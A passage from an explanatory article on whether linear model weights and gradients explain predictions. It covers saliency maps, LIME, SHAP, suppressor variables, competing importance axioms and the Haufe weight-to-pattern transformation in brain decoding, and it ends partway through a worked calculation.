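# Gradients and model weights as explanations, and where the reading of linear models as glass boxes fails

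## Why weights and gradients are read as explanations

A machine learning model takes in a list of measurements, called features, and produces a prediction, such as whether an email is spam, how long a patient will stay in hospital, or what a photograph shows. Explainable AI is the subfield that tries to work out why a model made a particular prediction. Most of its methods are attributions, which score each feature by how much it matters to a prediction or to the model as a whole.

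Linear models seem to need no separate explanation method. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its weight or coefficient, and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights has the whole model. People therefore call it a glass box, in contrast to the black box of a large neural network, and read its weights as the explanation, taking a large weight to mean that a feature is important. For neural networks, researchers use the gradient in place of the weights and read it the same way.

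Critics object that an excellent linear model can put a large weight on a feature that, by itself, carries no information about the quantity the model predicts. Defenders reply that the weights perfectly describe the model itself. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a feature to be "important".

### A linear model and its gradient

A linear model is f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where x is the list of d features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient of any model at an input x lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes while the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the rate for feature j is w_j at every x. A saliency map displays the size of the gradient for each feature. For images, where the features are pixels, the map is a picture that is bright where the gradient is large.

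A hypothetical spam filter scores emails with f(x) = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, where x₁ is the number of links in the email and x₂ is the number of messages the recipient has already exchanged with the sender. Email A has one link and four earlier messages, so its score is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Email B has three links and two earlier messages, so its score is 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. An extra link raises A's score from 1 to 3 and B's from 6 to 8. An extra earlier message lowers either score by 0.5. The gradient is (2, −0.5) at both emails and at any other.

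A filter usually reports a probability, though, and the gradient of that probability is only partly constant. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, treats f(x) as a logit, a score that it converts to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w. It always points the same way as w, because p(1 − p) is a single positive number that multiplies every entry. Its length is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. For email A, p is 0.73, and for email B it is 0.998, so the probability is about eighty times less sensitive at B than at A to both links and earlier messages.

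People who debug linear models regularly look at the product of a weight and the feature's value, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. More generally, the contribution of feature j is w_j(x_j − baseline_j), where the baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing there" or "nothing unusual". Sundararajan and colleagues argue that some baseline is hard to avoid, because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a situation in which the cause is absent. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image.

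Contributions change from input to input, and the choice of baseline can flip their sign. Compared with an email that has no links and no earlier messages, A's single link contributes +2. If the average email has two links and three earlier messages, the same link contributes −2 compared with that average, because A has one link fewer. Both figures are correct, and in each case the contributions add up to the difference between A's score and the baseline's score.

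| | Email A (1 link, 4 earlier messages) | Email B (3 links, 2 earlier messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient of the logit | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| Probability of spam | 0.731 | 0.998 |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.393, −0.098) | (0.0049, −0.0012) |
| Contributions, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (6, −1) |
| Contributions, baseline (2, 3) | (−2, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

SHAP, a very popular attribution method, uses the average baseline. For a linear model, at least when the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its deviation from its mean. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses this result.

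Gradient and contribution can rank features in opposite orders even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a model of the capital that two investments yield after ten years: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has a much larger gradient, but if someone has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 euros of the final capital and the second only 10,000. An investor needs the gradient to decide where the next euro should go, but needs the contributions to account for the money already there. The statement "the weights explain the prediction" is therefore ambiguous even before any data come in.

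### From linear scores to neural networks

In machine learning, gradients were first used as explanations for single decisions. Earlier methods mostly ranked features for a whole dataset. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) pointed out that such a ranking can hide how a feature's importance varies from point to point. In their toy example, one class fills a triangle in the plane. Both coordinates matter equally overall, but along two of the triangle's edges the class depends almost entirely on one of them. They therefore defined an "explanation vector" for each point as the gradient of the model's predicted probability of the positive class at that point. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value shows by how much. Because they differentiate the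 probability rather than the logit, the vector's length would vary between inputs even for logistic regression.

One test of gradients as explanations used 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. A nonlinear model was trained on 2,000 of the compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations. The gradient was then computed at each of the other 4,512, and the substructures were ranked by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, but in steroids their gradient was slightly below zero, which fits a 1983 report by toxicologists that steroids are immune to this effect.

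This is evidence that gradients can match facts about the world, but it comes from one dataset, for which an outside list of right answers happened to exist. Baehrens and colleagues note in their appendix that local gradients explain the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation".

Image saliency followed, and its inventors argued for it explicitly from the linear case. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class, such as "dog". They begin with a linear score, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as one long list of pixel values, and write that "the magnitude of elements of w defines the importance of the corresponding pixels". Their only support for this is that it is easy to see. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, so they use a first-order Taylor approximation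 of the score near a given image. The approximation also has the form w·I + b, but w is now the gradient of the score at that image, so it changes from image to image. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry of w (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels).

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the gradient in a second way: the pixels with the largest gradient are those that need the least change to move the score the most. This follows from the definition. They then say one can expect such pixels to lie where the object is, which doesn't follow, because it is a claim about the photograph rather than the network's arithmetic. They tested it by using the gradient maps as seeds for a colour-based segmentation in a 2013 object-localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations.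 Their own fully supervised entry from the year before had an error rate of 50.0%. The maps evidently hold some information about location, though the segmentation step had to fill them out first.

A third route leads back to linear models from outside the network. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to gradients at all. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME

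- represents the document as a list of ones and zeros, one for each word, present or absent;
- generates thousands of variants by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each;
- fits a linear model to the results, in which variants close to the original count for more and only a handful of words may have a nonzero weight.

The weights of this surrogate are the explanation. The features are ones and zeros, so the weight of a present word equals its contribution relative to a baseline without the word, and the two readings that differed in the investments example agree here. In the best-known example, a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94% of held-out examples. Applying LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents,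 and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

This discovery was useful, and it understandably made linear weights seem like a sufficient explanation. But the word "Posting" had both a large weight and a strong association with the class in the data, so the example cannot show whether a weight measures a word's association with the class or its effect on the model's output. LIME also rests on the assumption that a reader who has a short list of linear weights needs no further explanation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) suggest that linear models may be called "glass boxes" partly because their gradient is the same at every input, particularly where researchers use linear surrogates to explain complex models.

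### The claim today, and the best case for it

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) already complained of the "enduring popularity" of the claim that linear models are interpretable, and recent work still makes it. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang's slides on *Neural Additive Experts* for the 2026 AISTATS conference introduce the linear model under the title "A Fully Interpretable Model". *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) calls linear regression the simplest inherently interpretable model. A clinical review, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), recommends logistic regression and similar models as the first choice when the stakes are high, because one can inspect their prediction logic directly. Neuroscientists make the same argument when they fit linear models between stimuli and brain activity, but in *Beyond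 linear regression* (2022), Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues accept it only for some research goals. They argue that reading individual weights requires features with plain names, such as "faces" or "vertical lines", and becomes difficult when the features correlate.

Some researchers who report this belief dispute it. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace it to the "apparent one-to-one correspondence between features and weights", but dispute it for correlated features. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) criticises the custom of judging a feature's importance by the strength of its weight. The term "glass box" has shifted towards a wider family, additive models, which replace each straight-line term w_j x_j with a curve. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, describes glass-box models as those whose prediction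 process is inherently visible, but adds that the curves and contour plots of current additive models are often too irregular for practitioners to understand.

The most serious defence of such models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin argues that if a separate explanatory model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. If it matches on, say, 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the black box on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of them. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because users can read the explanation from the model itself.

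If the input to a linear model changes by any list of amounts d, the output changes by exactly w·d. From email A to email B, the links go up by two and the earlier messages go down by two, so the score rises by 2 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 5, from 1 to 6. The equation holds for changes of any size, in any combination of features, from any starting point, and no explanation of a deep network has a guarantee like that.

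Rudin's claim is narrower than the slogan. What makes a model interpretable depends on the field, and for tabular data it usually includes sparsity, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore count *sparse* linear models as fully interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that when hundreds or thousands of features are active, nobody can grasp why a model made a prediction, even if every weight is visible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, and a weight explains little when its feature is hard to understand.

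Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, and does not promise that the weights reveal the latter. Inspecting a model gives people a chance to catch errors. Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models permit a *decision* about trust, which may well be a decision to distrust. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant gains and exposed false assumptions about where the data came from. That example stretches the defence a little, because it extends from understanding the model to understanding the data. The 2021 definition likewise includes helping people understand the model, its predictions "or the data", but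 an exact account of the model gives no assurance about the data.

### Four questions about one feature

Someone who asks whether links matter in the spam filter may want to know any of four things: how the filter's score changes when the entry for links changes; whether the number of links, taken alone, carries information about whether an email is spam (a marginal association); whether it adds information for someone who already knows the history with the sender (a conditional association); or whether removing the links from a spam email would make it legitimate.

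The weight determines exactly how the score responds to the number of links, but it can be useless for predicting how removing links affects whether the email is spam. A spammer who deletes all three links from email B lowers the logit from 6 to 0 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, but the email is as much spam as before. The two effects are easy to confuse because "the effect of one more link" can describe either. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), which presents a method that fits a new linear model for every row of a table, warns that practitioners may over-read the method's coefficients as causal evidence.

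Marginal and conditional association are both facts about the data, and people confuse them more easily. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers have any association with the disease (marginal), or which ones the clinic could stop measuring without making its predictions worse (conditional). Neither kind of association implies the other. If two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when they land differently, neither coin alone helps predict the target, but the two together determine it. This is conditional association without marginal association. The reverse occurs when the target equals a feature x₁, and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise. Then x₂ predicts the target very well on its own but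 adds nothing once x₁ is known.

In the noisy-copy example, the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. A reader who reads weights as marginal association would conclude that x₂ has nothing to do with the target. Weights are closer to conditional association. If the relation is truly linear and data are unlimited, a feature has a nonzero weight exactly when it improves the prediction beyond what the other features allow. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, notes that conditional association is substantially harder to estimate than marginal association.

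Researchers disagree about which of these to call "importance". Wilming and colleagues tentatively define it by marginal association, so a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Linear weights can fail badly by this standard, because a suppressor variable, which has no marginal association with the target, can have a large weight if it cancels noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) justifies this strict standard by arguing that debugging models and making scientific discoveries both require a method that gives no credit to statistically irrelevant features. The argument is convincing for discovery but less so for debugging, since an engineer may very much want to know that the model relies on such a feature.

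*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and the spam filter fits this view well. An engineer who wants to know how a spammer might get past the filter needs its response to each entry, which the weights (2, −0.5) fully describe. But the weights don't show how links, earlier messages and spam vary together, which a researcher would need to know to learn what distinguishes spam from other mail.

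## A two-feature classifier that puts its largest weight on noise

Two features are enough to produce a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors. The first records the signal of interest mixed with a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, so x₁ = signal + disturbance. The second records only the disturbance, so x₂ = disturbance. The best linear rule has weights w = (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The two weights are equally large, although the second sensor records none of the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, one can safely conclude from two nonzero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the two sensors.

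### Deriving the weights

In their next example, the noise gets the larger weight. A classifier has to separate two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Within each class, the two features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Their averages are μ₊ = (1.5, 0) in class +1 and μ₋ = (−1.5, 0) in class −1, so the classes differ in x₁ and not at all in x₂. Both classes have the same covariance matrix:

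Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The variance of x₁ is 1.02 and that of x₂ is 0.15. Their covariance is −0.30, so when x₂ is above its average, x₁ tends to be below the average for its class.

For data of this kind, the rule that makes the fewest errors is linear, and its weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages. The calculation takes four steps:

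- The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − (−0.30)² = 0.063.
- The inverse is Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02].
- The difference between the averages is (3, 0).
- The weights are (0.45, 0.90)/0.063 = (7.14, 14.29), which is proportional to (1, 2).

The decision depends only on the direction of w, so the classifier chooses class +1 when x₁ + 2x₂ is positive. Feature x₂ contains no information about the class, yet it has twice the weight of x₁, the only feature that does.

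Adding x₂ with twice the weight of x₁ cuts errors from about 69 per thousand cases to about 10. With x₁ alone, the class averages lie 1.5 from the boundary and the standard deviation is √1.02, so each average is 1.485 standard deviations from the boundary and the classifier is right 93.1% of the time. A classifier using x₂ alone can only guess. Because x₂ averages zero in both classes, the averages of x₁ + 2x₂ are still ±1.5, but the variance falls to 1.02 − 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42. This puts the averages 2.315 standard deviations from the boundary and raises accuracy to 99.0%.

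For example, suppose a member of class +1 has x₁ = −0.3 and x₂ = 0.8. A classifier using x₁ alone would put it in class −1. But an x₂ of 0.8 usually comes with a disturbance of about −1.6 in x₁. Adding 2 × 0.8 to x₁ cancels that disturbance and gives 1.3, which is on the correct side.

### What makes the noise weight grow

Wilming and colleagues solve the problem for any noise of this type. If the noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, the noise in x₂ has standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between the two is c, then the optimal weights satisfy

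w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂.

In the example, c is −0.77, s₁ is 1.01 and s₂ is 0.39, so the right-hand side is 2. It is also minus the slope of the line that best predicts the noise in x₁ from x₂. That slope is −0.30/0.15 = −2, so the rule adds 2x₂ to remove the predicted noise.

The weight on x₂ therefore grows relative to the weight on x₁ when the two noises are more strongly correlated, when x₁ is noisier, or when x₂ fluctuates less. Halving the fluctuations of x₂ while keeping the correlation the same doubles its relative weight, because the rule has to scale x₂ up twice as much to cancel the noise it shares with x₁. The ratio has no upper limit. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that linear models can put arbitrarily high weights on features that have no statistical association with the target.

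The large weight on x₂ is partly due to scale, and a common precaution is to standardise the features first by dividing each by its standard deviation. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the formula for standardised regression weights with two features, which reduces to β₂/β₁ = −r₁₂ when x₂ is uncorrelated with the target. Here r₁₂, the correlation between the features over the whole dataset, is −0.43, so the weight on x₂ falls from twice that of x₁ to 43% of it. Once both features are standardised, a lone suppressor can never have a larger weight than the feature whose noise it cancels. But its weight is zero only if the correlation is zero, and anyone who reads weights as importance would still see 43% as a substantial contribution.

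A reader also can't tell from the weights whether a feature is a suppressor. In a second, invented dataset, both features carry the signal. The class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the noise is uncorrelated between the features, with variances 1 and 0.5. Each weight is then the difference between the averages divided by the variance, which gives 2/1 and 2/0.5, again proportional to (1, 2).

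| Classifier | Accuracy, data of Haufe and colleagues | Accuracy, invented data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 93.1% | 84.1% |
| x₂ alone | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 99.0% | 95.8% |

Both datasets lead to the same classifier. In one, x₂ has no predictive value by itself, and its weight of 2 removes noise. In the other, x₂ is the better of the two predictors, and the same weight adds independent evidence. Inspecting the classifier cannot show which role the weight plays, because the difference is entirely in the data.

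### Suppressors outside the textbook

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model has to correct for age to identify high readings. Suppose the normal reading is 100 plus half the person's age, and the risk depends only on the excess over normal. A 30-year-old with a reading of 130 has an excess of 15, while a 70-year-old with a reading of 140 has an excess of only 5. The right score is the reading − 0.5 × age − 100. Older people get the disease exactly as often as everyone else, but a hasty reader would take the negative weight on age to mean that they get it less often.

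*Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea of such variables to Mendershausen, who wrote in 1939 of "clearing variates", which are unrelated to the outcome but related to other predictors. Horst named them suppressor variables in 1941. The name refers to their suppression of irrelevant variation in the other predictors, as *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) explains. Horst expected suppressors generally to have negative weights. The weight of +2 above is an exception because the noises in that example are negatively correlated.

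Later definitions differed from Horst's. According to Friedman and Wall's *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (2005), Darlington defined a suppressor in 1968 as a predictor with a negative weight in a regression where no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome. Conger argued in 1974 that a suppressor is defined by its effect on the weights of other variables, not by its own weight. The two-feature example also meets Conger's definition. In a least-squares regression on the class labels, the weight of x₁ is 0.46 when x₁ is the only feature and rises to 0.56 when x₂ is added.

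Friedman and Wall brought the definitions of suppression together. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), which presents software for simulating suppression, reports that Friedman and Wall held each predictor's correlation with the outcome fixed and varied the correlation between the predictors, and that different kinds of suppression appeared and disappeared as they did so. In the two-feature example, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and x₂ has a correlation of 0. With these held fixed, a regression would explain 69% of the variance in the labels if the features were uncorrelated with each other. It explains 84% at their actual correlation of −0.43, and would explain all of it at ±0.56, the most extreme value possible given the other two correlations. The noise feature x₂ adds more to the regression as its correlation with x₁ gets stronger, even though it stays uncorrelated with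 the class.

Real cases exist but are messier. Pandey and Elliott report a 2003 study by Walker of administrators' salaries at American educational institutions. Education level had almost no correlation with salary (0.010 at public institutions and 0.014 at private ones), but it correlated with other predictors, including age. Adding it to the regression raised the explained variance from 26% to 28% at public institutions and from 22% to 36% at private ones, and its weight was negative. In another study from the same year, paid work experience did not significantly predict employment among college students with disabilities, but adding it to the model raised a measure of explained variance from 0.13 to 0.46. This second case is weaker evidence, because a feature can have some association with the outcome even when the association is not statistically significant.

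Pandey and Elliott believe that suppressors are more common than researchers recognise, and Haufe and colleagues write that they occur widely, but neither paper estimates how often. An association of exactly zero must be rare in observational data, so the more usual problem is probably a weakly associated feature with a disproportionately large weight. *cc-Shapley* accordingly defines suppressors more broadly, to include features that carry some information of their own.

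### The statistical association property

One response to weights that mislead in this way is to set a requirement for correct importance scores, such as the statistical association property. In Haufe and colleagues' version, an attribution method has this property if any feature it gives a statistically significant nonzero importance is, on its own, statistically associated with the target. The method may miss features that are associated with the target, but it must not assign significant importance to features that aren't. A method that always returned zero would meet this requirement, so the property can rule out methods but cannot show that a method is good.

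Linear weights fail the test because they give x₂ a score of 2, and only zero is allowed. SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods also fail. The pattern that the 2013 paper computes from the weights and the covariance is (1, 0), which passes.

The 2026 paper lists three purposes for which people want explanations and argues that all three depend on this property.

The first is to diagnose and correct models. A radiologist who learns that a cancer classifier gives high importance to tissue unconnected with cancer may dismiss the classifier as wrong, when it is only using that tissue to correct for something. Confounders make diagnosis harder. A confounder influences both the target and another feature, which creates an association between them that may be missing in new data. Wilming and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors. An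 engineer who mistook x₂ for a confounder and deleted it would multiply the error rate by almost seven.

The second is scientific discovery. In the blood pressure example, researchers who search the model's important features for unknown risk factors would report age as a finding.

The third is to find something to change in the world. A bank customer or a doctor may look for a feature they can change to improve the outcome as well as the prediction. Changing a suppressor can change the model's output, but it doesn't affect the target. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the target itself. They also say that the property isn't sufficient for this purpose. A symptom is associated with its disease and so may receive importance, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

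The warning is sound, but I would not go as far as "necessary".

If people leave the two switches of a stairwell lamp up or down at random, the lamp behaves like the target in the earlier two-coin example. Neither switch alone carries information about the lamp, so the property rules out giving importance to either. Yet flipping either switch changes the lamp, and finding that out would be a real discovery. The 2026 paper's example of a hoped-for discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. If that interaction were pure, no factor alone would carry information about the disease, just as with the switches. Applying the property to pairs of features would allow giving importance to the two switches, but also to the pair x₁ and x₂.

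### The case for the weight

Defenders of weights can reply that x₂ does carry information about the class when x₁ is also known. When x₁ = 0, exactly between the class averages, the two classes are equally likely if x₂ is unknown. If x₂ is then found to be 0.2, about half a standard deviation above its average, the logit is 14.29 × 0.2 = 2.86 and the probability of class +1 is 95%. If x₂ is −0.2, the probability is 5%. So x₂ is very strongly associated with the class, conditional on x₁.

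This association arises because x₁ is a collider, a variable with two causes, here the class and the disturbance. The causes are independent, but someone who knows their combined effect can work back from one to the other. If a disturbance pushed x₁ down and x₁ is still average, the signal must have pushed it up. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) analyses suppression from this causal perspective, and *cc-Shapley* treats suppression and "collider bias" as two aspects of the same phenomenon. The word "bias" fits if the aim is to learn what causes what, but the association is real, and using it for prediction removes six out of every seven errors.

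Of two patients who both have a reading of 140, the 30-year-old is 25 above normal for their age and the 70-year-old only 5, so the older patient is at lower risk. The weight of −0.5 on age correctly reflects this, which is useful to a doctor who has the reading. The hasty reader's mistake was to conclude that older patients are at lower risk in general, when this holds only between patients with the same reading.

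Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, turn this view into a rival requirement, the minimal axiom. It says that a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the target given all the other features. They prove that squared weights meet the axiom whenever the target follows a generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The two-feature example belongs to this family because its true logit is exactly 7.14x₁ + 14.29x₂, so the nonzero weight on x₂ correctly reflects a conditional association. Estimated weights may be far off when data are limited or features are strongly correlated, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard that as a problem of inference that does not change what the true weights mean.

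Reyero Lobo and colleagues also appeal to scientific discovery. In their example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target depends only on the first, so the second is redundant, like the noisy copy described earlier. Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores on which SHAP is based, still give the second feature some importance, and they warn that this leads to false discoveries. The statistical association property would allow this result. Each side therefore says the other's standard produces false discoveries, and each is right by its own definition of a discovery.

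No single score for x₂ can satisfy both the statistical association property, which requires its importance to be zero, and the minimal axiom, which requires it to be nonzero. Ewald and colleagues state more generally that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at once, so the doctor in their biomarker example needs two scores.

A drawback of conditional association is that it depends on which other features were recorded. Suppose the second sensor in the opening example picks up the heartbeat with a little noise of its own, and engineers add a third sensor that records the heartbeat perfectly. The best rule is now x₁ − x₃, and the weight on x₂ drops to zero, although neither x₂ nor its relation to the signal has changed. The marginal association of x₂ would have stayed the same. Ewald and colleagues therefore distinguish association given all the other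 features from association given a chosen group of them. The second shows whether that group could replace the feature.

### Whether the classifier uses x₂

Haufe and colleagues write that examples like these call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". In one example, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target, so the best rule is x₁ + x₂. They argue that intervening on x₂ would not affect the output, which is true if x₁ changes with x₂ according to the equation. The weight on x₂ is still 1, because the gradient measures how the output changes when x₂ changes and x₁ is held fixed.

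*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) separates the true features of an object from the numbers that someone plugs into the algorithm. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) draws the same line, and calls the first "variables" and the second "features". Changing the number leaves every other input as it was. Changing the thing in the world may move other inputs too. For the rule x₁ + 2x₂, the results are as follows:

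| Change | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ + 2x₂ | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the entry for x₂ by 0.5 | unchanged | +0.5 | +1 | unchanged |
| A disturbance raises x₂ by 0.5 and lowers x₁ by 1 | −1 | +0.5 | unchanged | unchanged |
| The class switches from −1 to +1 | +3 | unchanged | +3 | changes |

The gradient describes the first row, which matters to an engineer because entries do go wrong. If the second sensor drifts and always reads 0.5 too high, accuracy falls from 99.0% to 89.0%, which is worse than if the classifier had never had x₂. If the sensor fails and always reads zero, accuracy falls to 93.1%. An importance score of zero for x₂ would not reveal either risk. The weight, rather than the statistical association property, is the right standard for this kind of diagnosis.

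The second row gives the covariance between x₂ and the output across the dataset, which is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. In this example the two are also fully independent, so you can't learn anything about x₂ from the outputs alone. The large weight on x₂ removes its influence from the output. If that weight were zero, the classifier would rely on x₁ alone, and its output would correlate with x₂ at −0.43.

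Whether the second row describes a real intervention depends on what causes the noise, which can't be determined from the covariance matrix or the classifier's 99.0% accuracy. If x₂ itself causes the noise in x₁, then changing x₂ in the world also changes x₁, and the output stays the same on average. If something else causes the noise in both, as when a heartbeat disturbs two sensors, then shielding the second sensor changes x₂ but not x₁, so the output changes just as it does when someone edits the x₂ entry.

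The distinction matters for fairness. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model may use the attribute because it contains information about work performance, or only to remove an irrelevant influence from its output. Suppose that a test score equals ability plus a five-point bonus for one group, which had access to coaching, and that ability doesn't differ between the groups. A model that subtracts five points for members of that group ranks applicants by ability, while a model with zero weight on group membership favours the coached group. The weight shows whether group membership enters the calculation, but a regulator who wants to know whether the decisions favour a group has to look at how test scores, ability and group membership vary together.

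## Weights and patterns in brain decoding

Brain decoding means predicting what a person sees, does or intends from recordings of their brain activity. The usual decoder is a linear classifier. Its features may be voltages at electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), readings from magnetic sensors around the head (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), or the activity of voxels, the small cubes of tissue into which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain. Each feature has a location in or around the head, so researchers can colour each location by the feature's weight and show the weights as a map of the brain.

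For many years, most studies examined one electrode or voxel at a time and asked whether its activity changed with the task. A decoder combines all the electrodes or voxels, so it can cancel noise they share and pick up weaker signals. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, a decoder that predicts well on new data shows that the recordings contain information about the task. Its accuracy doesn't show where that information is, but its weights seem to. In a tutorial on MEG, *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) call it tempting to read a sensor's weight as a measure of the information the sensor carries.

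Haufe and colleagues wrote their 2013 paper to argue against this habit. Someone who builds a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate decoding, and it hardly matters which electrodes get large weights. But a surgeon who has to remove tissue without damaging a function needs to know which tissue is involved in that function. If the two features of the earlier classifier were readings from two patches of cortex, a surgeon who relied on its weights of (1, 2) would protect the patch that contains only noise and might cut into the one that contains the signal.

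Weights over time can mislead in the same way. Suppose a decoder detects whether a person has just seen a stimulus, using brain activity from before and after its presentation. The change in activity is more informative than the later activity alone, so the decoder subtracts the earlier activity from the later and gives both a large weight. A reader who took a large weight as evidence of a response would wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared.

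*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* uses the connections between children's brain regions to predict their test scores. It warns that head movement in the scanner can act like the heartbeat in the earlier two-sensor example. Most previous studies of this kind directly interpreted the weights or the features that a model had selected.

### From filter to pattern

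Haufe and colleagues trace the error to a confusion between two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal produces the recordings:

x = a·s + noise,

where s is the signal, a single number that changes from moment to moment, and a is the pattern, a list of how strongly the signal appears in each feature. A backward model runs the other way and estimates the signal from the recordings:

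ŝ = w·x,

where w is the filter. Neuroscientists also call the two encoding and decoding models when the signal is something known, such as which picture the person saw. The weights of a linear classifier are always a filter.

A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. If it only had to amplify, the best filter would point in the same direction as the signal's pattern. To suppress a strong disturbance, it has to turn away from that direction until it is nearly perpendicular to the disturbance's pattern. Each weight is a compromise between the two tasks, and you can't tell from the weight alone how much each task contributed. The weight may even have the opposite sign from the signal at that location.

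To recover the pattern, one can ask how well the decoder's output predicts each feature, which reverses the usual direction of prediction. The derivation is short:

- Take feature x_j and fit a straight line that predicts it from the output ŝ. The slope of the best line is Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).
- The output is w·x, so Cov(x_j, ŝ) is the sum of Cov(x_j, x_k)·w_k over all features k. This is entry j of the covariance matrix times the filter.
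- Collecting the slopes for all features gives a = Cov(x)w / Var(w·x).

Parra and colleagues proposed this regression in 2005. Haufe and colleagues later proved that its result is the only pattern for which the leftover noise is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. For several signals, W and A become matrices with one column per signal, and the formula becomes A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹. Many neuroscientists call this calculation the Haufe transformation. It applies to linear models, but researchers have since extended the idea to additive models and neural networks.

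The two-feature classifier can serve as a test. The covariance matrix has to describe the whole dataset, so the distance between the classes counts as well as the noise within them. The class averages of x₁ are ±1.5, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to its variance of 1.02. The total covariance is therefore [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], and with w = (1, 2):

- Cov(x)w = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).
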